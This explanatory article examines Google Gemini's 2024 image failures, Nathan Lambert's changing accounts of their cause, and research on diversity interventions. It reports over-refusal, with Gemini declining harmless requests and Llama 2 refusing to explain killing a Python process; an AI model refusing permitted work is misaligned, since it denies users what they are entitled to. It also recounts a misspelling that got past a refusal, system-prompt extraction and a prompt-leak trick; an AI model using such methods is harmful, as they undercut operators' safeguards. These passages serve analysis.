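# Nathan Lambert's explanation of Google Gemini's 2024 image failures

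## What Gemini drew, and the layers of the system that drew it

Gemini is Google's chatbot, which gained the ability to generate pictures in February 2024. Within three weeks, it had drawn Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and refused requests for pictures of white couples. Google then disabled its pictures of people for about six months. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the later stages of training language models, explained the episode as an engineering failure in which Google had corrected for bias too strongly, using tools that nobody yet controlled well. Others blamed ideology, a timid company culture or a hurried launch. These explanations concern different parts of the system.

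### The events of 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, as it announced in *Bard's latest updates*. The feature was free and available in English in most countries. The chatbot was renamed Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

The complaints that spread in the week of 19 February began with ordinary requests. The BBC's *Google to fix AI picture bot after 'woke' criticism* includes a post by Debarghya Das, a computer scientist, who wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. His examples included "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", and the results seemed to show almost only people of colour. A post on 20 February, reproduced by Fortune (2024), showed racially diverse German soldiers. A user who had posted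 such pictures told The New York Times that Gemini would not at first generate an image of a German soldier of 1943, but produced one when he misspelled the word as "Solidier".

A post of 21 February, which Reason (2024) reprinted, showed Gemini's pictures of American founders, Vikings and popes side by side. According to The Washington Post (2024), the request for a Founding Father produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, a darker-skinned man and an Asian man, all in colonial dress. The popes were an Indian woman and a Black man. Elon Musk, the owner of X, amplified the posts, and the New York Post put one of the images on its front page.

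It is unclear how often Gemini did this, and viral screenshots are a poor guide. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts produced the viral images, and reporters who ran their own tests got similar results only some of the time. Robertson's Verge article *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* describes a request for a US senator from the 1800s that returned what looked like three women of colour and an Asian American man. On the same day, a request for "the Founding Fathers" gave Robertson almost exclusively white men. A Washington Post reporter who tested Gemini before the shutdown got white people for prompts including an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple.

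Google made its first apology on the afternoon of 21 February, when Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Gemini, said that drawing a wide range of people was generally a good thing but that the tool was "missing the mark here". He promised further tuning for historical subjects. On the morning of 22 February Google paused Gemini's ability to draw people. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, published a longer explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Business Insider's *Google has a new 'woke' AI problem with Gemini* (2024) reported that by 27 February the complaints had spread to Gemini's text answers.

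On 28 August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would gradually start generating pictures of people again, using a newer image model, Imagen 3 (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). Paying subscribers got early access, starting in English. Google wrote in *New in Gemini* that it had also improved its test sets and its red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own product to find its faults. Gemini still would not draw photorealistic, identifiable individuals or children.

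### Two faults, not one

Gemini had two faults, which Raghavan's post listed separately. Much of the public argument treated them as a single failing, that Gemini would not show white people.

One problem was that Gemini drew a variety of people where history allows little or none. The clear cases are the German soldiers and the senators, since the first woman entered the US Senate only in 1922. Some of the other viral examples are less clear. The Washington Post pointed out that several cardinals considered possible successors to Pope Francis were Black, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. Robertson noted that a varied set of portraits is a reasonable answer to "an American woman". The complaint there has to be that white women were missing or rare, not that the images were historically wrong.

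The other fault was over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request after mistaking it for a sensitive one. The New York Times reported that Gemini produced images of Chinese couples and Black couples on request but refused to produce images of white couples. In screenshots, it replied that it could not generate people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones". Applying that rule unequally made the refusals more than a nuisance. Gemini also refused some requests that named no race. On 21 February, it refused Robertson's request for an American president from the 1800s and a colleague's request for a Viking. Google had already said it was working on the problem, so some of these later refusals may have resulted from hasty fixes.

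The distinction matters because a step that adds variety to a request changes the picture, while a refusal requires part of the system to block the request. Several parts of the system can do either.

### From a request to a picture

The feature joined two models, a language model that conversed with the user and a separate image model, Imagen 2, that drew the pictures. The language model had to pass Imagen 2 a description in words. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, had described a different design, in which a model could output images directly, with no verbal description in between.

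Google's launch posts give few details of what happened between the prompt and the image. They mention care over training data, "technical guardrails" and filters against pictures of named people. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) covers the image generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT a few months before Google's launch. It gives far more detail and is the best public guide to how such a chain works.

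Some of the layers consist of ordinary words, and others consist of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output. The times in the table are rough.

| Layer | What it is | What a change alters | How quickly the maker can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text or captioned pictures from which a model learns | Weights, through a new training run | Months | The maker |
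| Base model | The product of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training | Weights | Months | The maker, unless it publishes the weights |
| Post-training | Later training towards the behaviour the maker wants | Weights | Days to weeks | The maker; users see only the resulting behaviour |
| System prompt | The maker's instructions, placed before the user's words | Words | Minutes to hours | The maker, and users who trick the chatbot into repeating it |
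| Prompt rewriting | A change to the user's request before it reaches the image model | Words | Minutes to hours, if written instructions control it | The maker, and on some services outside developers |
| Image model | The model that turns a description into a picture | Weights | Weeks to months | The maker, unless it publishes the weights |
| Output filter | A check on the finished picture | Which pictures reach the user | Hours for a new threshold, longer for a new classifier | The maker; users notice only a missing picture |

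**Training data.** An image model learns from pictures with captions. *Imagen 3* (2024), by Google's Imagen 3 Team, describes removing unsafe, violent and low-quality pictures, then AI-generated ones, and using Gemini models to write extra captions. Such choices can have unintended effects. Women were over-represented among the sexual images that OpenAI's earlier filters removed, and the filtering made the model less likely to draw women in general. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones. The remaining data also affects what a model draws by default. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. A bias correction is any step meant to stop a model from showing mostly one kind of person when the request doesn't specify one, and a company can attempt one at almost every layer.

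**The base model.** After pre-training on text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and where 2009 falls in the calendar. A post-trained model answered that it was Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

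**Post-training**, in the narrow sense, is further training that changes the weights of a pre-trained model. Google's Gemini report describes the usual sequence. The company collects prompts that resemble real use, then trains the model on demonstrations of good answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Human raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and their choices become the preference data. Google uses this data to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by how well people would be expected to like it. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

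Safety fine-tuning uses methods of this kind to make a model refuse or soften harmful outputs, but its effects are hard to control precisely. The reward model only approximates what people want, as Lambert stresses, and training can optimize too far for that approximation. If the model starts refusing too much, engineers usually train it again with new data, because there is no single line in the weights that they can find and delete.

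Training runs vary greatly in size. According to Lambert, a few thousand examples can substantially change a model's manner. The reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, took four weeks on 200 graphics processors, though that was a heavier job than correcting a chatbot's manners in 2024. Even a small run calls for new tests afterwards, because changing the weights can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

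The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions in plain language that the model receives with each user's request. Users do not normally see it. Albergotti (2024), in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, recounts how Dylan Patel of the publication SemiAnalysis tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt, which included an instruction to "use all different descents with equal probability" in pictures of people. Such a rule is easy to change, but it is much harder to predict what the model will do with it across millions of requests.

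In ChatGPT, the system prompt shaped the next layer, prompt rewriting. The language model expanded the user's request into a longer description, removed the names of public figures, added details of appearance for people the user hadn't described, and sent the result to DALL·E 3. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post a hypothetical example for Gemini in which "portrait of a chef" becomes "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous".

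The difficult part of the rewriting is deciding when to do it. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to add such details only to requests that lacked them, but early versions overdid it, sometimes putting people into scenes that had none or giving human features to things that were not human. On an internal test of the desired behaviour, where only the differences between scores are meaningful, the untuned system prompt scored 60.8 and a tuned one 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step by GPT-4, OpenAI's main language model at the time, raised the score to 75.3. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because the extra step took time and added complexity.

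Most users never learn what text the image model received, but developers sometimes do. Microsoft, which offers DALL·E 3 through its cloud service, gives them the rewritten text in a field named "revised_prompt".

The image model, Imagen 2, was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the description remains. It had its own training data and weights. If the description it received specified an Asian woman in a German uniform of 1943, it worked correctly by drawing one, even if the result looked absurd to someone who had asked only for a soldier.

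The **output filter** acts after a picture is drawn. OpenAI's system runs classifiers, small models that sort pictures into acceptable and unacceptable, and can block a picture before the user sees it. A company can also rank pictures instead of blocking them. Mitchell suggested that Google might have generated, say, ten images, sorted them by skin tone and shown the top four. That was conjecture, but ranking like this can change the mix of people users see without changing either model or the prompt.

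OpenAI also screens incoming messages with classifiers and keeps lists of blocked words, and ChatGPT itself can refuse requests. A request can therefore fail in at least four places, and the user may not be able to tell which one stopped it.

Some people use "post-training" loosely for everything a company does after pre-training, including system prompts and filters. Google has used the term in both the narrow and the loose sense. Its Gemini report uses it only for further training of the model, while the Imagen 3 Team lists filtering and watermarking a finished product's images among its post-training mitigations. The distinction matters because a fault in post-training in the narrow sense may take weeks of new training to fix, while a fault in the loose sense could take only an afternoon of editing.

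## What Lambert said, from February 2024 to 2025

Nathan Lambert commented on the Gemini episode at least four times in a year, and he did not always blame the same part of the system. In February 2024 he was a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models along with their training data and code. He also wrote the newsletter Interconnects and later a textbook on RLHF. He left Ai2 in June 2026 (*Farewell Ai2*, Interconnects) and now runs Trillium Labs, which he calls his new post-training non-profit (Lambert 2026, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*).

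Lambert did not work on Gemini, and his information came partly from conversations with other researchers he did not name. His statements are therefore informed opinion, not testimony about what happened inside Google.

### The first post

Lambert first commented on the failures in *Google ships it* (2024), published on 22 February, the day Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. *Google ships it* mostly reviews Gemma, a family of small models whose weights Google had released the day before, and discusses the pictures in only one paragraph near the top. Lambert wrote that Google had drawn criticism for "too strongly adding bias corrections to their model", much as OpenAI had with its earlier image generator, DALL-E 2. He had gathered from researchers that RLHF and safety fine-tuning are much harder for a multimodal model, which handles both pictures and text, than for a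 model that handles only one. He therefore expected the episode to be "more of a blip than a major story".

In a podcast interview five days after the post, Lambert discussed why multimodal training is harder, which the post does not explain. Developers often start with a language model and add image handling later. If they have already run RLHF on the text model, the new training may undo some of it, and Lambert said nobody yet knew whether to repeat RLHF at each step or wait until the end. Human judgments also become harder to collect. A rater can read two poems and pick one, but to compare two summaries of a three-hour video, the rater needs to know what happened in it.

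These difficulties are real, but they don't explain Gemini's pictures well. Imagen 2 worked from a written description, so Gemini could produce a picture of a Black German soldier in 1943 without any failure of multimodal RLHF. The explanation would fit the single-model design in Google's 2023 technical report better. Lambert may have had that design in mind, although he did not say so.

His forecast did not hold up well either, since Google kept the feature off for about six months. Only the opening lines of the post's last section, on "Gemini's woes", are outside the paywall. In them, Lambert welcomed Google's new readiness to "ship it" and expected some bumps, because companies were launching products in areas where researchers had never worked. His engineering explanation therefore allowed for a hurried launch from the start, and he considered the haste good for the field.

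### The conversation with Castricato

Lambert gave his fullest account on 27 February, when he interviewed Louis Castricato, a researcher at the open research group EleutherAI who had recently founded the startup Synth Labs. The machine-made transcript, in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, has some garbled words, but the argument is clear enough.

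Castricato first thought that he had seen this before. OpenAI had added demographic words to DALL-E 2 requests, which users discovered when some of the words appeared in the pictures. He considered this a quick patch that gets a company 90% of the way in 1% of the time, though those percentages are his impression and not measured. He thought companies should instead make sure that the training data or the RLHF data represents people evenly, which also gives others something to audit. A company cannot do that after it has trained the model, but it can still insert words into the prompt. He called such solutions "hacky" and thought they arose because developers in general could not yet reliably control what their models do.

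Castricato went further, arguing that such biases would not be easy to remove afterwards even with infinite resources, because a correction has to be fair to users who want different things from the same model. His evidence was that, as far as he knew, OpenAI had still been adding words to requests until recently, despite the money it was spending on its main consumer product. That inference is weak, because OpenAI may have kept the patch as good enough for the price, just as it launched DALL·E 3 without the second rewriting step that had scored better.

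Lambert agreed with Castricato about the pictures. He said a prompt had somehow ended up in the finished product, and called this a "big goof". He also said that Meta's image generator in WhatsApp still forced diversity into pictures of several people and that Microsoft's Copilot had the same problem, but he gave no counts or test prompts for either product. If he was right, a motive specific to Google explains less than its critics supposed, although the companies could have shared an outlook.

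He also called the images a "red herring", a phrase he credited to Swyx, a host of the Latent Space podcast. He was more interested in the chatbot's text. He and his colleagues at Ai2 had just been working with the base model of OLMo, their language model, and he said that base models often respond to "hello" with something crude from an odd corner of the internet. He had never seen a base model with its biases already corrected, so someone must add the correction later, probably through the preference data.

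Some companies get this data by hiring firms such as Scale and Surge to supply the labellers, and others do the work in-house. Lambert thought the difference hardly mattered, because the labellers probably came from similar workforces and received similar instructions either way. He was more concerned with how those instructions shaped the labellers' choices, which the companies then used to train their models.

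A base model's rudeness shows that developers add good manners later, but it does not show that the model starts without political leanings. A year later, on a podcast with Lambert, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argued that internet text leans slightly to the left because its writers have been richer and younger than the general population, and that a model trained on it keeps some of that slant. Lambert replied only that a base model can express such views. Some of what Gemini's critics disliked in its text answers may therefore have come from pre-training rather than from instructions to labellers.

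### Why nobody could trace the cause

If the preference data was at fault, finding the faulty part would have been very difficult. In a small experiment, Castricato had trained several models on the same RLHF dataset, leaving out a different random 10% each time. The models' behaviour differed visibly, but he found the differences extremely hard to quantify and said there was almost no way to know what in the missing data had caused them.

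The sizes of these datasets help explain why. Lambert said open projects used 50,000 to 100,000 training samples and Meta's Llama 2 used about 1.5 million, and he guessed that closed models like Gemini used around 10 million. Removing a tenth of even a 100,000-sample set takes out 10,000 comparisons. Any of them could be responsible for a change, alone or together with others, and testing them separately would take thousands of training runs.

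Castricato described these trials in conversation and gave no figures, so they support only a modest conclusion. Two models trained on identical data can also differ by chance, and a careful experiment would measure that difference first. Removing comparisons at random is also imprecise. A Google engineer who suspected the guidelines on race could have removed only the comparisons they affected, if somebody had recorded which ones those were. Lambert doubted that companies kept such records. He said that companies tell labellers to do a certain thing and the labellers do it, but the company may not know which data point is responsible for which behaviour.

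Lambert gave a related example from Hugging Face, the AI company where he worked before Ai2. His team there considered No Robots, an instruction dataset written by professionals, its most valuable data, but adding it to a model's training data didn't improve any benchmark score. So a developer can be fairly sure that some data matters without having a measurement that shows it.

### A published spec as a test of intent

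A document might show what a company intended even if the weights cannot. In May 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it would help clarify when something was "a bug vs. a decision". Lambert welcomed the document in the Interconnects post *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* and wrote that he would love to see the equivalent for Gemini from when Google shipped a model that "went totally off the rails".

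A picture alone cannot show whether Google intended the result. Gemini could have produced an Asian soldier in a 1943 German uniform because its engineers wanted variety in every picture, or because they wanted it only in modern scenes but failed to make the system recognise the exception. If Google had written a rule that Gemini should vary people's appearance when a request leaves it open, unless history settles the question, the soldier would be a bug. If the rule had no exception for history, the system would have followed its instructions, and critics could dispute Google's decision.

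The same test applies to the refusals to draw white couples. If the rule was against choosing people by race, Gemini's mistake was drawing Chinese and Black couples, but if the rule allowed such requests, its mistake was refusing to draw white ones. The whole pattern would be deliberate only if the rule treated white people differently.

Lambert also thought that a model spec suits a product better than a bare model, and that a spec for Meta's Llama 3 would therefore have to cover the whole meta.ai service. A similar spec for Gemini would have covered its prompts and filters as well as its weights. Outsiders could then have compared the pictures with Google's intentions before anyone knew which layer had failed.

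Lambert thought such a document was valuable for accountability. He pointed out that the law often gives more weight to intent than to action, and that people who know what a company is aiming for also know what to ask it to change. He quoted a member of OpenAI's product team who said that principles are easier to debate than "hyper-specific screenshots", which were largely what people had argued over in Gemini's case.

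The test only works if the document existed before the fault appeared and the engineers and labellers followed it. Lambert was willing to take OpenAI's spec at face value, partly because he believed the training team already had a similar document for collecting RLHF data. A more suspicious reader would want to see the labellers' instructions and the prompts. A spec can also omit a case, and the resulting fault is then an oversight rather than a bug or a decision. Even with a spec, people can disagree about what is neutral. OpenAI expected its principle of assuming an objective point of view to be the most contentious in the document.

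### The prompt and the weights, a year later

Lambert returned to the subject in February 2025, when he and Patel appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). The host, Lex Fridman, brought up Gemini's Nazi soldiers as an example of companies censoring their models, alongside the refusal of Chinese models to discuss the events at Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

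Lambert thought these cases had little in common. A model learns facts mostly in pre-training, and he considered it almost impossible to remove one. A company would have to find every mention of it in terabytes of text, including wordplay and coded language. RLHF and other post-training shape a model's behaviour in general. He said the Gemini system had an "extra thing put into it" that changed its behaviour dramatically.

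Before explaining what the extra thing was, he talked about Llama 2, whose chat models Meta had released in 2023. When asked how to kill a Python process, or stop a running program, the model replied that it could not talk about killing. In his textbook, Lambert attributes such refusals to models giving too much weight to single words like "kill". On the podcast, he said he did not think Meta had meant to do this, and that the excessive emphasis on safety was "baked into the model weights".

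A few minutes later, Lambert said nearly the opposite about Gemini. He said that Google had finished training its model, and that a prompt in the product built on top of it rewrote users' requests "to boost diversity or something". The results were blatantly wrong. He blamed the prompt's presence on "some sort of organizational failure" and added that "the model weights might have been fine". When Fridman asked whether the rewriting came at the very end of the pipeline, Lambert compared it to a system prompt and said that rewriting is normal practice, because image models draw better pictures from fuller descriptions.

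Llama 2's refusals were part of the model, so anyone who downloaded it got them too. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* describes one way to train them out, using preference data that gives refusals less weight for borderline requests such as the one about Python. A faulty rewriting prompt can be fixed without retraining the model.

Lambert's 2025 explanation, a prompt that adds variety, can account for the soldiers and the senators, but not for Gemini's refusals to draw white couples. Llama 2 is the more natural comparison for those refusals, since a model trained to be careful about race could overreact to the word "white" as Llama 2 did to "kill". Lambert never made that connection. In the interview with Castricato, he had mentioned the refusals as a later wave of complaints but did not say what caused them.

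This is Lambert's most specific statement and also his most hedged. He named no source for the prompt and said he had not followed in much detail how Google's executives dealt with the matter. The statement is best read as what a well-connected specialist had come to believe after a year.

### Whether the fault lay in post-training

Lambert uses "post-training" narrowly, so saying that Google's post-training failed may not be an accurate summary of his view. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that can be checked. All three change a model's weights. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he also distinguished post-training from "systems afterwards", and a prompt that rewrites requests is one of those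 systems.

By this definition the label fits his first post, where he blamed the difficulty of RLHF and safety fine-tuning. It fits only part of what he told Castricato, because he blamed the preference data for the problem with Gemini's text but a prompt for the problem with its pictures. In his post on the Model Spec, he does not single out any layer. What he told Fridman fits only the loose sense of the term, which includes prompts and filters. Lambert never announced that he had changed his mind, so people who quote only the 22 February post will give an explanation of the pictures that he seems to have dropped within a week.

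### What his account leaves open about motive

Lambert never argued at length against the view that ideology produced the pictures. He came closest in the interview with Castricato, where he said that he knew people working on such systems and that the way things end up like this is not what many people think. He did not say what many people think, or what the engineers had wanted. He later said that the prompt was there to boost diversity, which implies that somebody wrote it for a purpose, but he treated the result as an accident.

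His view of preference data leaves still more room for deliberate choices, because developers routinely write their wishes into that data. According to Interconnects, when a model should not answer a request, they mark the refusal as the chosen response and the answer as the rejected one. This method can also be used for purposes other than safety. A later Interconnects post on character training, the shaping of a model's personality, states that developers with the right data can steer models "in whichever direction you point them". One of its examples is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which insisted on checking Musk's opinions on sensitive issues.

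In Lambert's later teaching, even Llama 2's refusals look less like a purely technical fault. *Lecture 9*, which accompanies his textbook, attributes them largely to an overly cautious period of development, when safety was one of the few things RLHF could really steer, and says the method itself was not to blame. This explains the refusals by what developers cared about. By 2025 he believed the leading companies had gained very fine control over their models through RLHF, so poor tools would be a better excuse for a failure in 2024 than for a later one.

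Google could therefore have deliberately instructed its labellers about race and still been surprised by the effect on Gemini. If Castricato's experience is typical, Google's engineers would have struggled to trace the behaviour to that instruction.

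## Traces in the images, and experiments on bias correction

In 2025, Lambert blamed a hidden prompt for the failures but cited no source. Some of the evidence for such a prompt comes directly from Gemini's pictures and replies, which contained traces of added text. Researchers have also measured how such text affects historical images.

### Words on a sign

Users had already found that OpenAI's system added words to their DALL-E 2 requests. They asked for a person holding "a sign that says" and stopped there. The system put its demographic words at the end, so DALL-E 2 drew them as the sign's text. In February 2024, users reported that the trick also worked on Gemini. A request for a historically accurate medieval English king "with a sign that says" reportedly produced a sign reading "black african".

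The trick works because the image model receives the maker's words and the user's words as one string of text, with nothing to separate them. SQL injection exploits the same weakness by getting a database to run text typed by a visitor as if it were a command.

The sign suggests that words were added to the prompt before it reached the image model, because if Gemini's variety had come only from Imagen 2's weights, there would have been no added words to print. But the report about Gemini is second-hand, and nobody seems to have counted the failed attempts. A language model might also have invented the text to finish an incomplete sentence, although "black african" would be an odd choice for an English king.

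### Replies about diversity "you mentioned"

Gemini's written replies are more ambiguous. In one screenshot, Gemini said its picture "incorporates the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". Some readers concluded that the user had asked for diversity and then hidden the request. One X user made this argument on 21 February in a Community Note, a correction that users can propose for a post, and added that the screenshot showed Gemini's mode for editing an earlier prompt. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves the note.

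A hidden rewriter would produce the same phrase, so the phrase is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Suppose a user asks for a pope, and the system replaces this with a request for popes of several ethnicities and both genders. If the chatbot writes its reply from the longer version, it can't distinguish the user's words from the added ones, so it attributes all of them to the user.

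The point about the editing mode is stronger, since a user could have asked for diversity first and left that request out of the screenshot. But this could explain only individual screenshots, not the similar pictures that Robertson and other reporters got from their own requests.

### The pipeline in Solana's report

Mike Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, which the online publication Pirate Wires ran in March 2024, gave the most detailed public description of Gemini's image system. His sources were unnamed people close to the project. By their account, a request went through these steps:

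1. The user asks for a picture in the chat, and Gemini recognises that the request is for an image.
2. Gemini passes the request to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite image prompts.
3. The smaller model turns "show me an auto mechanic" into several descriptions, such as a laughing Asian mechanic in overalls and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
4. A safety check screens the descriptions for self-harm, children, real people and similar subjects.
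5. The diffusion model draws the pictures.
6. A second safety check screens the pictures before the user sees them.

A third language model generated synthetic training examples for the rewriter from a several-page "preamble" on diversity. Google then trained the rewriter, a smaller model, on these examples with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

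Other evidence also supports the claim that prompts were rewritten. The sign trick suggests it, and Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* had reported it in February. The newsletter's author had also seen DALL-E 3 add gender and racial diversity to his own prompts. Google's launch posts mentioned filters against pictures of named people, which is consistent with the safety checks. The evidence for the small fine-tuned rewriter and the third model comes only from Solana's sources. Lambert's later account agrees about the rewriting, but he may have learned of it from reports like these, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

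The unsupported part matters for deciding where the fault lay. If Solana's sources were right, Google trained the diversity rule into the rewriter's weights with examples. That is post-training in the narrow sense, though of a helper model and not Gemini itself. Google could then have fixed the rule only by retraining the rewriter on new examples, a much smaller job than retraining Gemini.

This design could also make the system behave differently from how Google's preamble instructed. For example, the preamble might have contained an exception for historical subjects that appeared too rarely in the synthetic examples for the small model to learn. Outsiders cannot check this without the preamble.

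Solana's pipeline accounts for the soldiers better than it does for the refusals. None of the safety checks he lists would obviously stop a request for a white couple. Platformer also attributed the refusals to rewriting but did not explain how rewriting led to them. The reason Gemini gave was that it could not generate people by ethnicity, which suggests that the chatbot may have declined before any rewriting.

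### One request from start to finish

Suppose the rewriter had learned this rule: if a request involves people but does not give their ethnicity, write several versions with different ethnicities. The wording is invented, but it matches the behaviour Solana describes. Now suppose a user asks for an image of a German soldier in 1943.

Gemini recognises a request for a picture and passes it on. Because the request involves a person and "German" is a nationality, the rewriter treats the ethnicity as unspecified. It writes separate descriptions of a Black man and an Asian woman in 1943 German uniforms, and perhaps one of a white man. The safety check finds no child, real person or self-harm in any of them. Imagen 2 draws each description, and the second check finds nothing to block.

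Every component worked as intended, but none was designed to check whether the date determines what the soldier should look like. In the case The New York Times reported, Gemini refused at first, then complied when the user misspelled "soldier". This suggests that some check on sensitive wording did exist, but that it was designed to catch a different problem.

An ordinary test could easily miss such a fault. In a hypothetical test, Google tries 1,000 requests for pictures of people, 30 of them historical. If the rule fails on all 30 but no others, the system still scores 97%.

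The average can even rise because of the change that caused the fault. Suppose that without the rule, the system handled all 30 historical requests correctly but showed too little variety on 400 of the others, for a score of 60%. An engineer who compared only the totals would see the score rise from 60% to 97% and launch the new version. A separate score for the historical requests would have fallen from 30 out of 30 to zero.

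Spot checks are not much safer. If 3% of requests are historical, a tester who picks 20 at random has a 54% chance of getting no historical ones.

### What a diversity instruction costs in accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the Gemini case. The researchers wanted to test Gemini, but Google had already disabled its ability to generate pictures of people, so they used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image model with public weights.

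The test set has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each names a historical event and a group of participants, and records which races or genders took part and which were in the majority. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled them using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked a sample of 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked each model to draw the participants, first with a plain request and then with a phrase asking for diversity, either "from diverse racial groups" or an instruction to draw the scene as if anyone could have taken part, irrespective of skin colour or race. The FairFace classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial groups. The researchers measured accuracy mainly by the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly included or left out.

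DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% on the plain requests and between 56% and 57% with either diversity phrase. Stable Diffusion fell from 63.7% to 60.8% with one phrase and 58.6% with the other. DALL-E 3 also drew more racial groups than had taken part in the event, on average about 1.3 more with plain requests and 2.0 to 2.2 more with the diversity phrases.

The phrases reduced historical accuracy, but the models were already inaccurate without them. DALL-E 3's score without the phrases may be a flawed baseline, because OpenAI built the model to work with rewritten prompts and the service may already have been adding variety. Stable Diffusion has no such hidden step, so its smaller loss is cleaner evidence that the phrases themselves reduce accuracy. DALL-E 3's loss may be larger simply because it follows instructions more closely.

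Wan and colleagues then tested three fixes on DALL-E 3, each using a language model to prepare the instructions before DALL-E 3 generated the image. The table gives the same accuracy measure for race.

| Preparation before drawing | With "from diverse racial groups" | With "irrespective of" race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| The language model thinks step by step | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| It first states the relevant facts from memory | 66.1% | 60.9% |
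| It first reads relevant passages from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Retrieving the facts worked best and did better than even the plain requests. Step-by-step reasoning helped less reliably. In some cases the language model correctly inferred that only men had taken part in an event, then proposed ways to change this to satisfy the diversity instruction. Correct historical facts are therefore not enough if the instruction still takes priority over them.

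The retrieval result probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers found the passages by the same process they used to write the answer key. Even so, the pictures were wrong on almost a third of the group judgments. A company would also have to pay for a search and another model call on each request that needed them.

### Whether accuracy and diversity must conflict

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, using 19 statistics about the United States, such as poverty rates and life expectancy. Some of their questions had a factual answer, such as which group has the highest rate. Others described an individual case that group statistics should not decide, such as who is most likely to have shoplifted. The team tested six language models and four image models.

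The image models showed almost no knowledge of the facts. On race, where guessing among four groups would score 25%, they scored between 22.5% and 30.3%, while the language models scored between 39.8% and 54.6%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because requesting a portrait of a person "representing" the highest poverty rate is a strange way to test knowledge. Still, the results suggest that an exception for history has to come from the language model, since the image model is unlikely to supply it.

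Huang and colleagues also proved that accuracy limits diversity. They measured diversity as entropy, which is 1 when a model's answers to a question spread evenly over all groups and 0 when they always name the same one. If there are k groups and a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, its diversity score cannot exceed

−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(k − 1))] / log k.

With four groups, a model with 50% accuracy can score up to 0.90 for diversity. At 90% accuracy the maximum is 0.31, and at 100% it is zero.

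The proof is correct, but it applies only to accuracy and diversity on the same questions, where a model cannot give the one right answer and also vary its answer. A system can still be accurate about soldiers of 1943 and varied about mechanics. GPT-4o came fairly close to this in text, scoring 75% for accuracy on the factual questions and 97% for fairness on the others. To achieve both goals, Google had to tell the two kinds of request apart.

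### Why fairness tests missed the problem

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested that ability directly in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, though only in text models. They call it difference awareness, the ability to recognise when a difference between groups matters. They opened with Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis and added an example from its text answers, in which it recommended Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

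They first reviewed 37 existing fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model could get a perfect score on such a test by ignoring race and sex. This is worse than in the invented example above, where the test at least included the 30 historical requests.

Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the right answer is to treat two groups differently, as when a synagogue may prefer a Jewish candidate as director, and in the rest it is to treat them alike. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures, where guessing would score about 0.33.

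They also gave three of the larger models standard instructions to be unbiased, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. One model had correctly said that women were over-represented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to also distinguish between groups where they should not have. A single standing instruction thus tended to reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

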